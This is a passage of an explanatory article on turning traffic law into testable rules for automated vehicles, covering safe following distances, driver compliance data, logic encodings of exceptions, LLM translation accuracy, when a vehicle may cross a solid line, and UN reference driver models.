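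The rule about rear-end collisions leads to a minimum following distance. If a rear car is travelling at speed v behind a front car at speed w, and the front car suddenly brakes at a rate B, the driver or computer in the rear car takes a time ρ to respond. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b until it stops.

While its driver is reacting, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking. The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start has to be at least the difference:

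minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 21 m before it starts to brake and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 60.5 m to stop if it brakes at b = 4 m/s², and the front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is 56.5 m. With b = 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 36.3 m. The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a gap of 40 m at this speed. A car following at that distance therefore fails the test if b is set to 4 m/s² and passes if b is set to 6 m/s².

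Other plausible choices widen the range. The Munich group's motorway formula is similar but leaves out acceleration during the response time. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s² or more.

| Definition of a safe distance | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| RSS, braking at 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| Two-second rule | 40 m |
| RSS, braking at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| RSS, braking at 6 m/s², response time 0.5 s | 22 m |
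| Munich motorway formula | 7 m |

Seven metres is about one and a half car lengths, which no driving examiner would accept at 45 mph. It is roughly the shortest distance at which a machine with very fast reactions and excellent brakes could avoid a collision on a dry road, so it is better seen as a physical limit than as a standard of care.

The parameter b is the least braking that the rear car will apply when it has to, not the most it can manage. A company that wants its vehicles to follow closely can choose a high value, but they must then brake that hard whenever the gap becomes too short, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if someone is tailgating. A high value of B, which assumes that the car in front can brake very hard, makes the model safer but the driving more timid. In the extreme case, the rear car has to treat every car in front as if it were already standing still,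 which in the example means a gap of 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for human drivers, automated vehicles, and wet or icy roads. That seems logical to me, since a company that chooses its own parameters is setting the standard its own vehicles have to meet.

Under RSS, a short gap makes the situation "dangerous" and obliges the rear car to respond, but it is not a fault in itself, since another driver may have caused it. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that does this will not hit the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than *B*. When the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just long enough for the worst case, so the response ends either in a safe gap or at a standstill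 without contact, and the same argument applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur, and derived monitors from the proven model to test simulated cars.

RSS also covers oncoming traffic, which matters if the car crosses the centre line to give the cyclist room. The gap to an oncoming car has to be long enough for both to stop, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. If both are doing 30 mph, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the oncoming car brakes at 4 m/s² and the car on the wrong side at 6 m/s², the minimum gap is about 78 m.

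Researchers disagree about whether RSS counts as law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, object that it has no legal basis because it does not derive from any country's traffic law. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and says the boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. An authority could adopt RSS as its definition of a safe distance, but until one does, satisfying RSS does not show that a vehicle obeys the law.

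### How often do people break the formalised rules?

The Munich group ran its motorway rules on drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
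| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| All rules tested | 36.6% |

So nearly two-thirds of drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds, even with a very lenient definition of a safe distance. Some were surely tailgating, but others may only have been closing in on a slower vehicle before overtaking. The group's formula requires a car doing 36 m/s (about 80 mph) to stay 46 m behind a lorry doing 25 m/s, and plenty of drivers get closer than that before they pull out. No driver broke three further rules, on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but only because the situations they cover never arose.

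Esterle and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time in the German data and 4% in the Chinese. This is a share of time rather than of vehicles, so it doesn't conflict with the Munich figures. In both countries, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. (The Chinese drivers were not, of course, bound by German law.)

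The Munich group's rule for stop signs requires a car to stand still for 3 seconds, within 1 m of the stop line, before it crosses. About 90% of recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never crossed a stop line. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car that never meets a stop sign counts as obeying the rule. Compliance among the drivers who did cross must have been much lower. Many rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

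For lane changes, Esterle and colleagues counted only the moments when a rule applied. When they instead divided the same violations by the total length of the recordings, the violation rate fell almost to zero. Any report of an automated vehicle's compliance could mislead in the same way unless it counts only the moments when a rule applied.

The 3-second minimum is also an engineer's choice. The legal description that the group cites for the sign requires a driver to stop and give way but sets no duration. A driver who stops for two seconds at an empty crossroads therefore fails the test but has arguably obeyed the law.

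These recordings also help find mistakes in the formulas. If nearly every driver appears to break a rule, Esterle and colleagues first suspect an error in the formula. But if an engineer keeps adjusting a definition until most people pass, the test describes how people drive rather than measuring whether they comply with the law.

### Exceptions, and rules that lawyers can read

Few lawyers can check rules written in temporal logic, so Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, propose an intermediate language that reads like English but has a fixed structure: IF a condition holds, you MUST or MUST NOT do something, UNLESS an exception applies. Its terms come from standard vocabularies for operating conditions and driving behaviour. The advice on overtaking cyclists might become "IF overtaking a cyclist AND speed is at most 30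 mph, you MUST make sure that distance to the cyclist is at least 1.5 m". Testers can also use the IF part to work out which scenarios to build.

The structure doesn't remove vagueness by itself. Irvine and colleagues point to vague Highway Code phrases such as "slow down" and "when it is safe to do so", but a rule written in their language can still end with "road is clear ahead". They also allow rules that begin "be aware that", which nobody can verify from a recording of the vehicle's movements. The format does make such gaps easy to spot, which helps when lawyers and engineers have to agree on a text.

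Exceptions are harder to handle. Esterle and colleagues write them into the rule's condition, which works for a rule with four exceptions but means rewriting the formula whenever another is found. Sartor and Wyner (2025) keep them separate in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. They wrote Highway Code rules for junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into the programming language Prolog. In their version of rule 171, a vehicle that comes to a stop sign and a solid line across the road must stop before crossing the line unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". Other clauses define the exceptions, starting with emergency vehicles, so a programmer can add more without changing the rule. Sartor and Wyner also preserve the difference between "must" in rule 171, which is law, and "should" in rule 170 on giving way to pedestrians,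 which is advice.

One of their clauses grants an exception to any vehicle that has its own justification, such as rushing a patient to hospital. On its own, this clause would excuse almost any violation. Sartor and Wyner therefore add a separate "validator", which decides afterwards, as a police officer or judge would, whether the violation deserves a penalty. This part of the system is still a prototype.

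Another option is to write the rules in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a conclusion that would otherwise hold. For example, a police officer's signal to cross a solid line can override the general ban on crossing it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan applied this logic to overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan simulated several overtaking scenarios, checked whether the system could identify when it was safe to overtake, and had experts interpret the simulations.

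Sometimes two rules conflict and the law does not specify which is the exception. Esterle and colleagues found such a case in the German regulations, which give priority to traffic on the main carriageway but also require drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests a way to search for these conflicts automatically, by modelling each rule as a small state machine with a clock and running several together. Finding these conflicts helps legislators as well as engineers, because human drivers face them too.

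### Why traffic law resists translation

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), the legal scholar and computer scientist Henry Prakken examined how much of Dutch traffic law a machine could follow. He found it more promising than most law because there isn't much of it, it seldom changes, and it is fairly concrete, since drivers need clear rules to coordinate with strangers. It still presents several kinds of difficulty.

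Some traffic rules use vague terms. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken interprets as what is reasonable in the traffic, and they must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. To resolve the same problem in German law, the Munich group required a car to stop at a yellow light if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². This limit is sensible on a dry road, but a court would probably also consider factors such as ice or a lorry close behind.

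Other terms are clear to people but difficult for a machine to apply. Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. Anyone can recognise an elderly man struggling with a walking frame, but no formula based on positions and speeds will pick him out. Even a perfectly formalised rule can still produce a wrong verdict if the perception software misclassifies him. An assessor who relies on the vehicle's own logs will miss such errors, so the test needs an independent record of what was on the road.

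Dutch law also has a general rule against causing danger or impeding traffic, which overrides whatever the specific rules permit or require. In temporal logic, this would amount to adding "unless it is dangerous" to every formula, but nobody can list all the dangers in advance. Prakken gives the example of a Google car driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Californian police stopped it because they considered that it was impeding traffic. Under the Munich group's threshold for impeding traffic, 15 m/s below the permitted speed, the car would have passed. That threshold is for motorways, and in a 35 mph zone a car would fail the test only if it had almost stopped.

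Prakken also points out that courts apply the law to past events, while an automated vehicle has to classify its own next action in real time. This is less of a problem for testing, because a monitor that works on recordings has no time limit and can use data on what happened next. Prakken also argues that driving should be guided by rules rather than governed by them, because breaking a rule is sometimes socially acceptable, but even then someone has to specify what the law requires.

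Some rules make little sense for a vehicle without a driver. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, attribute this to the long-standing practice of binding manufacturers with precise technical rules and drivers with flexible, often vague ones. An ADS is subject to both. Under the Highway Code, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively, which is pointless for a vehicle with rear-facing sensors. A driver also has to make sure that children wear seat belts, and without a driver, that duty could pass to the vehicle or to an adult passenger. Formalising the rules can expose such questions, which only a legislature can settle.

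### Language models as translators

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to large language models. These are now the most common way to turn ordinary language into temporal logic, and they outperform earlier neural translators, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Results for traffic law are more modest. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a 2024 system that used GPT-4 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. Its accuracy was 72.91% with prompts that made the model reason step by step.

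In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on twenty rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. In their own method, the model identified who must do what, described the scene in full, mapped it to logic and then wrote the Prolog code. The other two methods gave the model nineteen worked examples, one with the rules in their original wording and the other with the rules in simplified English.

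| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four guided stages | 15 (75%) |
| Original wording with examples | 12 (60%) |
| Simplified English with examples | 11 (55%) |

With only twenty rules, a difference of three or four is weak evidence that one method is better. The tests all used GPT-4.1, from 2025, so newer models may well do better. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages. In one rule, one method's output had "and" instead of "or" for a lane used by traffic going straight ahead or turning left. Rules about waiting until a light turns green tended to become permanent bans, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

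One of the failures applies to the car behind the cyclist. Under German case law, a driver must not start to overtake if the lane has a solid line and is too narrow for overtaking without crossing it. None of the methods captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban.

An error rate of 25% would be unacceptable in a finished test, because a wrong formula produces wrong verdicts on every journey without warning, but it is much less of a problem in a first draft. At least one of the three methods was right for 17 of the 20 rules, so an expert comparing the drafts would often have had a correct one to choose from. Traffic codes are short enough for people to review every formula and then test it on recorded driving and on invented cases with a known answer.

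Better models should make fewer logical mistakes, but they can't determine the numerical limits. When a rule required a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often wrote an undefined term, "safe_distance". This matched the law, which doesn't define the distance either, so somebody still has to choose between 7 m and 56.5 m.

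## Should a competent vehicle ever break a traffic rule?

Even a vehicle with a correct formula for every traffic rule would sometimes be unable to obey all of them, or would make things worse by obeying them. An ambulance may need to get past when the vehicle can only make room by moving onto the pavement, or a fallen branch may block the lane so that the vehicle has to cross a solid line to get around it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that automated vehicles increasingly face everyday situations in which people's interests conflict and no course of action is clearly best.

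Human drivers use their discretion about when to break a traffic rule, and so do the police, who rarely prosecute a small breach that harmed nobody. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that an automated vehicle records its own speed and position, so an authority could find every breach. The developer also has to decide in advance, for a whole fleet, whether the vehicles may break a rule. It can make them obey every rule, wait for legislators to write exceptions, rely on a general legal defence such as necessity, or have them follow an explicit ranking of the rules.

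### The solid line at 12 mph and at 10 mph

British law forbids less than the bare rule about solid lines suggests. The rule comes from *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* and concerns double white lines, so let's assume that the solid line beside the car and the cyclist is the nearer of a pair. A driver must keep that line to the right of the vehicle. *Provisions applicable to signs in Parts 2, 4 and 6*, a later part of the same regulations, applies section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 to this marking, so a driver who ignores it commits an offence.

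The regulations then list exceptions that let a driver cross the line, if it is safe and necessary, to turn into a side road or a property, pass a stationary vehicle, avoid an accident or follow a police officer's directions. A driver may also cross it to pass a bicycle moving at no more than 10 mph. Rule 129 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* gives drivers a shorter version, which requires the road to be clear.

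The cyclist in the example is riding at 12 mph, which is 2 mph too fast for this exception.

| Option | Cyclist at 12 mph | Cyclist at 10 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | Lawful | Lawful |
| B: pass with a gap of 0.5 m | Obeys the line, but ignores the Code's advice and may be careless driving | The same |
| C: pass with a gap of 1.5 m, 1 m over the line | An offence | Lawful if necessary and the road is clear |

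A court would probably read "necessary" as necessary to pass safely. Option C could then qualify even though option B gets past the cyclist without touching the line, because option B leaves a gap of half a metre, which is not safe. If the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, a company might turn to the exception for "circumstances outside the control of the driver". That seems unlikely to work, since a cyclist's speed is always outside the driver's control and the 10 mph limit would then have no purpose.

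The physical difference between the two cases is small. Suppose the car passes at 30 mph and has to gain 30 m on the bicycle between pulling out and pulling back in. It covers 45 m of road if the cyclist is doing 10 mph and 50 m if the cyclist is doing 12 mph. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers the same distance, so the driver needs about 90 m of clear road in the first case and 100 m in the second. A legislature has to set the limit somewhere, and a fixed number is easy to test, but the vehicle then has to measure the cyclist's speed accurately. If its estimate can be wrong by 1 mph, a cautious developer would let it cross only when it measures the cyclist's speed at 9 mph or less. Cyclists also slow down when climbing, so the manoeuvre may become lawful just as the car approaches a crest and can no longer see whether the road is clear.

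Anyone formalising these rules has to check both the Highway Code and the regulations. Rule 165, in the Code's *Using the road*, bans overtaking across a solid line and adds only "but see Rule 129". Rule 129 omits some of the exceptions in the regulations, including the one for avoiding an accident. A formula based on Rule 165 alone would count some legal overtaking as a violation.

### Obeying every rule

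A good argument for strict compliance, made in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), is that if automated vehicles reliably obey the traffic code, legislators can change how they drive by changing the code. If a city cuts a speed limit from 30 to 20 mph, many human drivers will ignore the new limit, but a compliant fleet will slow down at once. The work was a collaboration between Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and colleagues at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, it grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law and the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving.

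A vehicle that strictly follows the rules stays behind the cyclist, who is riding at 12 mph. Three miles then take everyone in the queue 15 minutes instead of 6. The delay is annoying, but nobody gets hurt unless an impatient driver further back tries to overtake the whole line.

Now suppose the cyclist hits a pothole and falls in front of the car, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision, while the oncoming lane is empty. Hardly anyone would want the car to stay on its side of the line, and British law allows it to cross to avoid an accident. A vehicle that obeys the law, including its exceptions, therefore handles this case correctly. Strict compliance is harder to defend for rules whose exceptions are missing or vague.

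### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Reed and colleagues examined two such rules. They used published responses to a 2018 Law Commission consultation, whose 178 respondents included vehicle manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals. They also asked experts they knew informally. The respondents and experts aren't a representative sample of any group, but their answers are a good source of arguments.

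British speed limits have an exemption for emergency services but none for an ordinary driver who wants to avoid a crash. Some respondents wanted the same strict limits for automated vehicles. They argued that any tolerance would become the real limit, and that the tolerance given to human drivers is left over from inaccurate speedometers and lapses of attention, which don't apply to a machine. Others would allow brief speeding, perhaps for 5 or 10 seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. None of them wanted vehicles to go much faster than the limit, or to speed because a passenger asked.

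There is some case for speeding briefly to finish overtaking. A car doing 60 mph past a lorry doing 50 mph gains about 4.5 m per second. If it still needs to gain 20 m when an oncoming car appears, it will be on the wrong side of the road for another 4.5 seconds. At 70 mph, it would need a little over 2 seconds. The opponents replied that a driver who needs to speed should have abandoned the manoeuvre or never started it. They are right about the earlier decision, but that doesn't help a vehicle already alongside the lorry with no room to drop back. An assessor can accept the speeding and still fail the vehicle for pulling out.

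Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 gives a driver a defence for breaking the pavement rule if the purpose was "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". There is very little case law on what this covers. Most respondents would let an automated vehicle mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving, for example by letting another vehicle past in a narrow street. A minority opposed it in every case, because children, older people and people with impaired sight might not be able to get out of the way.

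Guidance conflicts even on the ambulance case. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group's report for the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020), gives mounting a kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle as an example of a breach that may be ethically permissible. But Reed and colleagues note that the Highway Code tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb in that situation.

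Recommendation 4 of the expert group's report starts from the view that traffic rules are a means to safety and not an end in themselves. It asks policymakers and researchers to use data from manufacturers to find the situations where compliance and safety conflict, and then choose one of three remedies:

- change the rule, so that the vehicle can act safely without breaking it
- hand control to a human, who decides whether to break it
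- let the vehicle break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge whether safety justified it

Changing the rule is the cleanest remedy when the problem is common and easy to describe. If 10 mph is too low, for instance, Parliament can raise it to 15 mph, and the new rule will be clear for both human drivers and automated vehicles. Changing the rule doesn't work for situations that nobody has thought of.

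Handing control to a human takes time. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react when the automation failed just before a curve, and none kept the car on the road. A remote operator could reasonably authorise a stationary taxi to climb a kerb for an ambulance, but couldn't intervene in time to save the fallen cyclist.

The last remedy covers emergencies but doesn't allow a breach for comfort or efficiency, so the car stays behind the cyclist at 12 mph. This restriction is a good one, though a company could get around it by describing a delay as a danger. Some respondents to the Law Commission argued that automated vehicles should keep up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, because slow vehicles frustrate other drivers and provoke unsafe overtaking. That may be true, but the same argument would excuse breaking almost any rule that slows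 people down. A regulator should at least ask for evidence that the danger exists on the kind of road in question.

### Necessity as a general defence

A general defence avoids the need to list every exception. In American law, a person who broke a rule can plead necessity, admitting the breach but arguing that there was no reasonable alternative. In *People v. Morris*, a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's version of the defence, as D'Amato and colleagues describe it, requires a real and imminent danger that threatened significant harm and that the defendant did not intentionally cause. The defendant must also have had no other reasonable way to avoid the danger, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

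D'Amato and colleagues turn the law into four principles that a developer can program in advance, numbered 0, 1, 2A and 2B:

- **0.** The vehicle owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one of them to resolve a conflict with another.
- **1.** It sets aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
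- **2A.** Otherwise it obeys every explicit rule.
- **2B.** Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that help traffic move, as long as they present no unreasonable risk.

These principles give the same answers as British law in the cyclist example. If the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, no collision is imminent and the law explicitly bans crossing the line, so the car stays behind. At 10 mph, the rule requires judgement about what is "safe" and "necessary", so the car passes when the road is clear. If the cyclist falls, the car may cross the line into an empty lane. When a developer thinks a rule holds up traffic without making anyone safer, D'Amato and colleagues want the developer to raise it with the regulator and keep obeying the rule in the meantime.

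They also consider a vehicle that caused its own emergency. If the car came up behind the cyclist much too fast, the company might lose the necessity defence, but the car should still swerve into the empty lane. Otherwise the software would have to put the company's legal position ahead of the cyclist's safety.

The principles are weakest where several people are at risk. For simplicity, D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however minor, and don't let the vehicle trade one person's safety for another's. Suppose the car can avoid the fallen cyclist only by passing so close to an oncoming lorry that it perhaps breaks a wing mirror. Principle 0 appears to forbid this, although most people would accept a broken mirror to save a life. Whether the car may do it depends largely on how close it can get to the lorry before it breaches its duty of care. D'Amato and colleagues want a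 minimum distance based on the vehicle's ability to manoeuvre, what other road users can reasonably expect, and the traffic code. They warn that a very cautious distance could rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked, and they think the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the duty of care requires.

### Ranking the rules

The remaining approach is to decide in advance which rules take priority over others. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A "rule" is a function that scores a possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above it, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.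 A "rulebook" is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

The planner treats one manoeuvre as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which the first does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. When all the rules are ranked in a single order of priority, the planner compares the manoeuvres' scores on the top rule and moves down to the next only if they tie.

Three rules are enough for the cyclist example. The clearance rule measures how far the gap falls short of 1.5 m, the line rule measures how far the car crosses the line, and the progress rule measures the time lost compared with driving at 30 mph.

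| Option | Clearance: metres short | Line: metres across | Progress: seconds lost per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| B: pass within the lane | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: pass with more room | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each option violates exactly one rule, so the car always breaks whichever rule is ranked lowest. If clearance ranks highest, option B is eliminated, and A and C tie until the other two rules are ranked. The car then stays behind if the line outranks progress, and crosses the line if progress outranks it. If clearance ranks lowest, the car squeezes past within the lane. If the three rules are unranked, no option beats another, and the rulebook leaves the choice to the developer.

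Censi and colleagues tested two rankings on a similar problem, with a parked vehicle in place of the cyclist. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planner moved the car over the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the order was reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. It never waited behind the obstacle, because "do not get blocked" was at the top of both rankings. That priority makes sense for a parked vehicle, which British drivers may cross the line to pass, but if a developer applied it to a cyclist riding at 12 mph, the car would break British law.

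A ranked system still needs exceptions. If the cyclist slows to 10 mph and the road is clear, the law no longer forbids crossing, so option C should score zero on the line rule. It then breaks no rule and wins under every ranking. A developer who leaves out the exception may try to get the same result by moving the line rule down the list, but that would also make the car cross when it shouldn't.

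Under a strict ranking, even the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If staying within the line ranked above making progress, the car would follow a 12 mph cyclist for twenty miles rather than let one tyre touch the line. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined into a weighted sum, which would avoid this. If one metre across the line counted the same as a minute's delay, the car would cross whenever it expected to be stuck for more than about 540 m. But somebody would have to justify the weight, because it would set how much delay warrants breaking the law.

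The order can also contain moral choices that are easy to miss. In another test, two vehicles appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions were ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the extra braking distance made the impact slower. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked above avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and had a harder crash with the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

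nuTonomy's own software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They thought that only human safety had an obvious place, at the top.

Reed and colleagues want to go further and have governments define "ethical goal functions". Such a function would score each action a vehicle might take, based on factors such as collision risk, the road, the weather and other road users, and the vehicle would choose the action with the best score. The vehicle would decide whether to exceed a speed limit or mount the pavement by comparing the expected results of each choice. Governments would set the function after public consultation, test it in simulation, and revise it as evidence came in. Different countries could use different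 functions.

Part of the argument for this was that AI could not learn human values from examples or apply them to new situations, which looks much less certain now than it did in 2021. The question of who should choose the values remains. A bigger problem is that Reed and colleagues don't propose a function, so nobody can check what it would do behind a cyclist. They also favour using it all the time, because exceptional situations are hard to define in advance. Traffic rules would then have little force of their own, since a high enough score could outweigh any of them. A ranking is cruder, but people can read it and argue about it.

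### Who chooses, and who is liable

Critics of any permission to break rules worry first that manufacturers will choose which laws to obey. A company that sells rides by the mile has an incentive to rank progress above staying within the solid line. Neither Censi and colleagues nor Reed and colleagues want companies to have this choice, and Reed and colleagues report that developers would rather have clear guidance. Censi and colleagues proved that a developer can add priorities to a rulebook, or new rules at the bottom, without reversing any preference the original rulebook settled. A regulator could therefore fix the order of clearance, line and progress and leave ride comfort to the companies, though they would also decide anything the regulator forgot to fix.

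Breaking rules can also make automated vehicles less predictable. Pedestrians who expect them to stop at every red light may step out in front of one that doesn't. This is a good reason to keep violations rare and limit them to emergencies, when other people can see that something is wrong. But strict compliance can surprise people too. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Noah Goodall, which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when they stopped at junctions probably contributed.

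Regulators could check for both problems before approval. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA, Tsipursky proposes that manufacturers identify the situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, and demonstrate what the vehicle will do in each. Remote operators would have defined powers, with a log of how they use them. For the solid line, such a test could use the same road with a cyclist at 9 mph, a cyclist at 12 mph and a cyclist who falls, each with and without oncoming traffic. A competent vehicle would stay behind the 12 mph cyclist, and would cross the line to get around the other two only when the oncoming lane was clear.

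Liability is harder to settle in advance. For a speeding offence in Britain, the prosecution has to prove only the speed, so good intentions are no defence. In a claim for compensation, the breach is evidence against the company, and lawyers will want to examine the software that led to it. A ranking set by the government would help a company show that its vehicle had the right priorities, but it shouldn't be a complete defence, because the vehicle can apply those priorities to the wrong facts. D'Amato and colleagues note that a car that swerves into a lane it can't see may be negligent, even if it was trying to avoid a collision. The same should apply to a car that crosses a solid line because its sensors measured a 14 mph cyclist at 9 mph.

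## How can a model of a good human driver set the pass mark?

Traffic law is little help in judging how an automated vehicle handles a conflict that somebody else starts. If a driver swerves into the automated vehicle's path on a motorway, only the other driver has broken a rule, whether or not they collide. An assessor still wants to know whether a good driver in the automated vehicle's place would have avoided a crash. One way to find out is to simulate the same conflict with a reference driver model controlling the vehicle.

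*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Engineers use recordings of real traffic to estimate the range of conditions that could reasonably occur in a conflict, such as how close another car is when it cuts in and how much slower it is going. They sample combinations of these conditions and simulate each one twice, once with the reference model driving and once with the ADS. If the model avoids the crash and the ADS doesn't, the ADS fails. If the model crashes too, the assessor classes the crash as unpreventable and doesn't hold it against the ADS, even if a better driver would have avoided it.

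### The first UN model

International rules already include this procedure. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Where it sets no specific rule, a system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and an annex offers two models of that driver as guidance. The models cover three conflicts: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one in front of it, or a car ahead brakes suddenly.

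The first model comes from Japan, where trained drivers took part in emergency-braking experiments to supply its parameters, according to Wang and colleagues. It can brake but not steer. When another car cuts in, the model works as follows:

1. The clock starts when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. Anything less counts as ordinary wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
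3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, and otherwise waits until it is.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, and stays there.

Suppose the model controls a car going 10 m/s (22 mph) faster than a car ahead in the next lane, and the slower car starts to drift into the faster car's lane. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second until the brakes take effect.

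| Stage | Duration | Gap used up | Closing speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m | 10 m/s |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m | 10 m/s |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m | 7.7 m/s |
| Full braking | 1.0 s | 3.9 m | 0 |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m | |

The distances in the first two rows are speed multiplied by time. In the third row, the braking rises steadily from zero to 7.6 m/s², so it averages 3.8 m/s² and reduces the closing speed by 2.3 m/s. The gap would shrink by 6 m in that time at a constant 10 m/s, but braking reduces this by about 0.5 m. In the last row, the distance is the remaining speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate, which gives 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 m.

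A crash is therefore avoidable if the gap is more than about 21 m when the 1.15-second delay begins. With a gap of 25 m, 13.5 m is left after the delay. The time to collision is then 1.35 seconds, so the model brakes, and it matches the other car's speed with 4 m to spare. An ADS that crashed in this case would fail. With a gap of 20 m, the model hits the other car at about 4 m/s, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

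For some cut-ins, the regulation sets a binding formula instead of relying on the model. The formula applies when the other car is travelling at a steady, slower speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. The ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than the closing speed (in m/s) divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. This is equivalent to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m.

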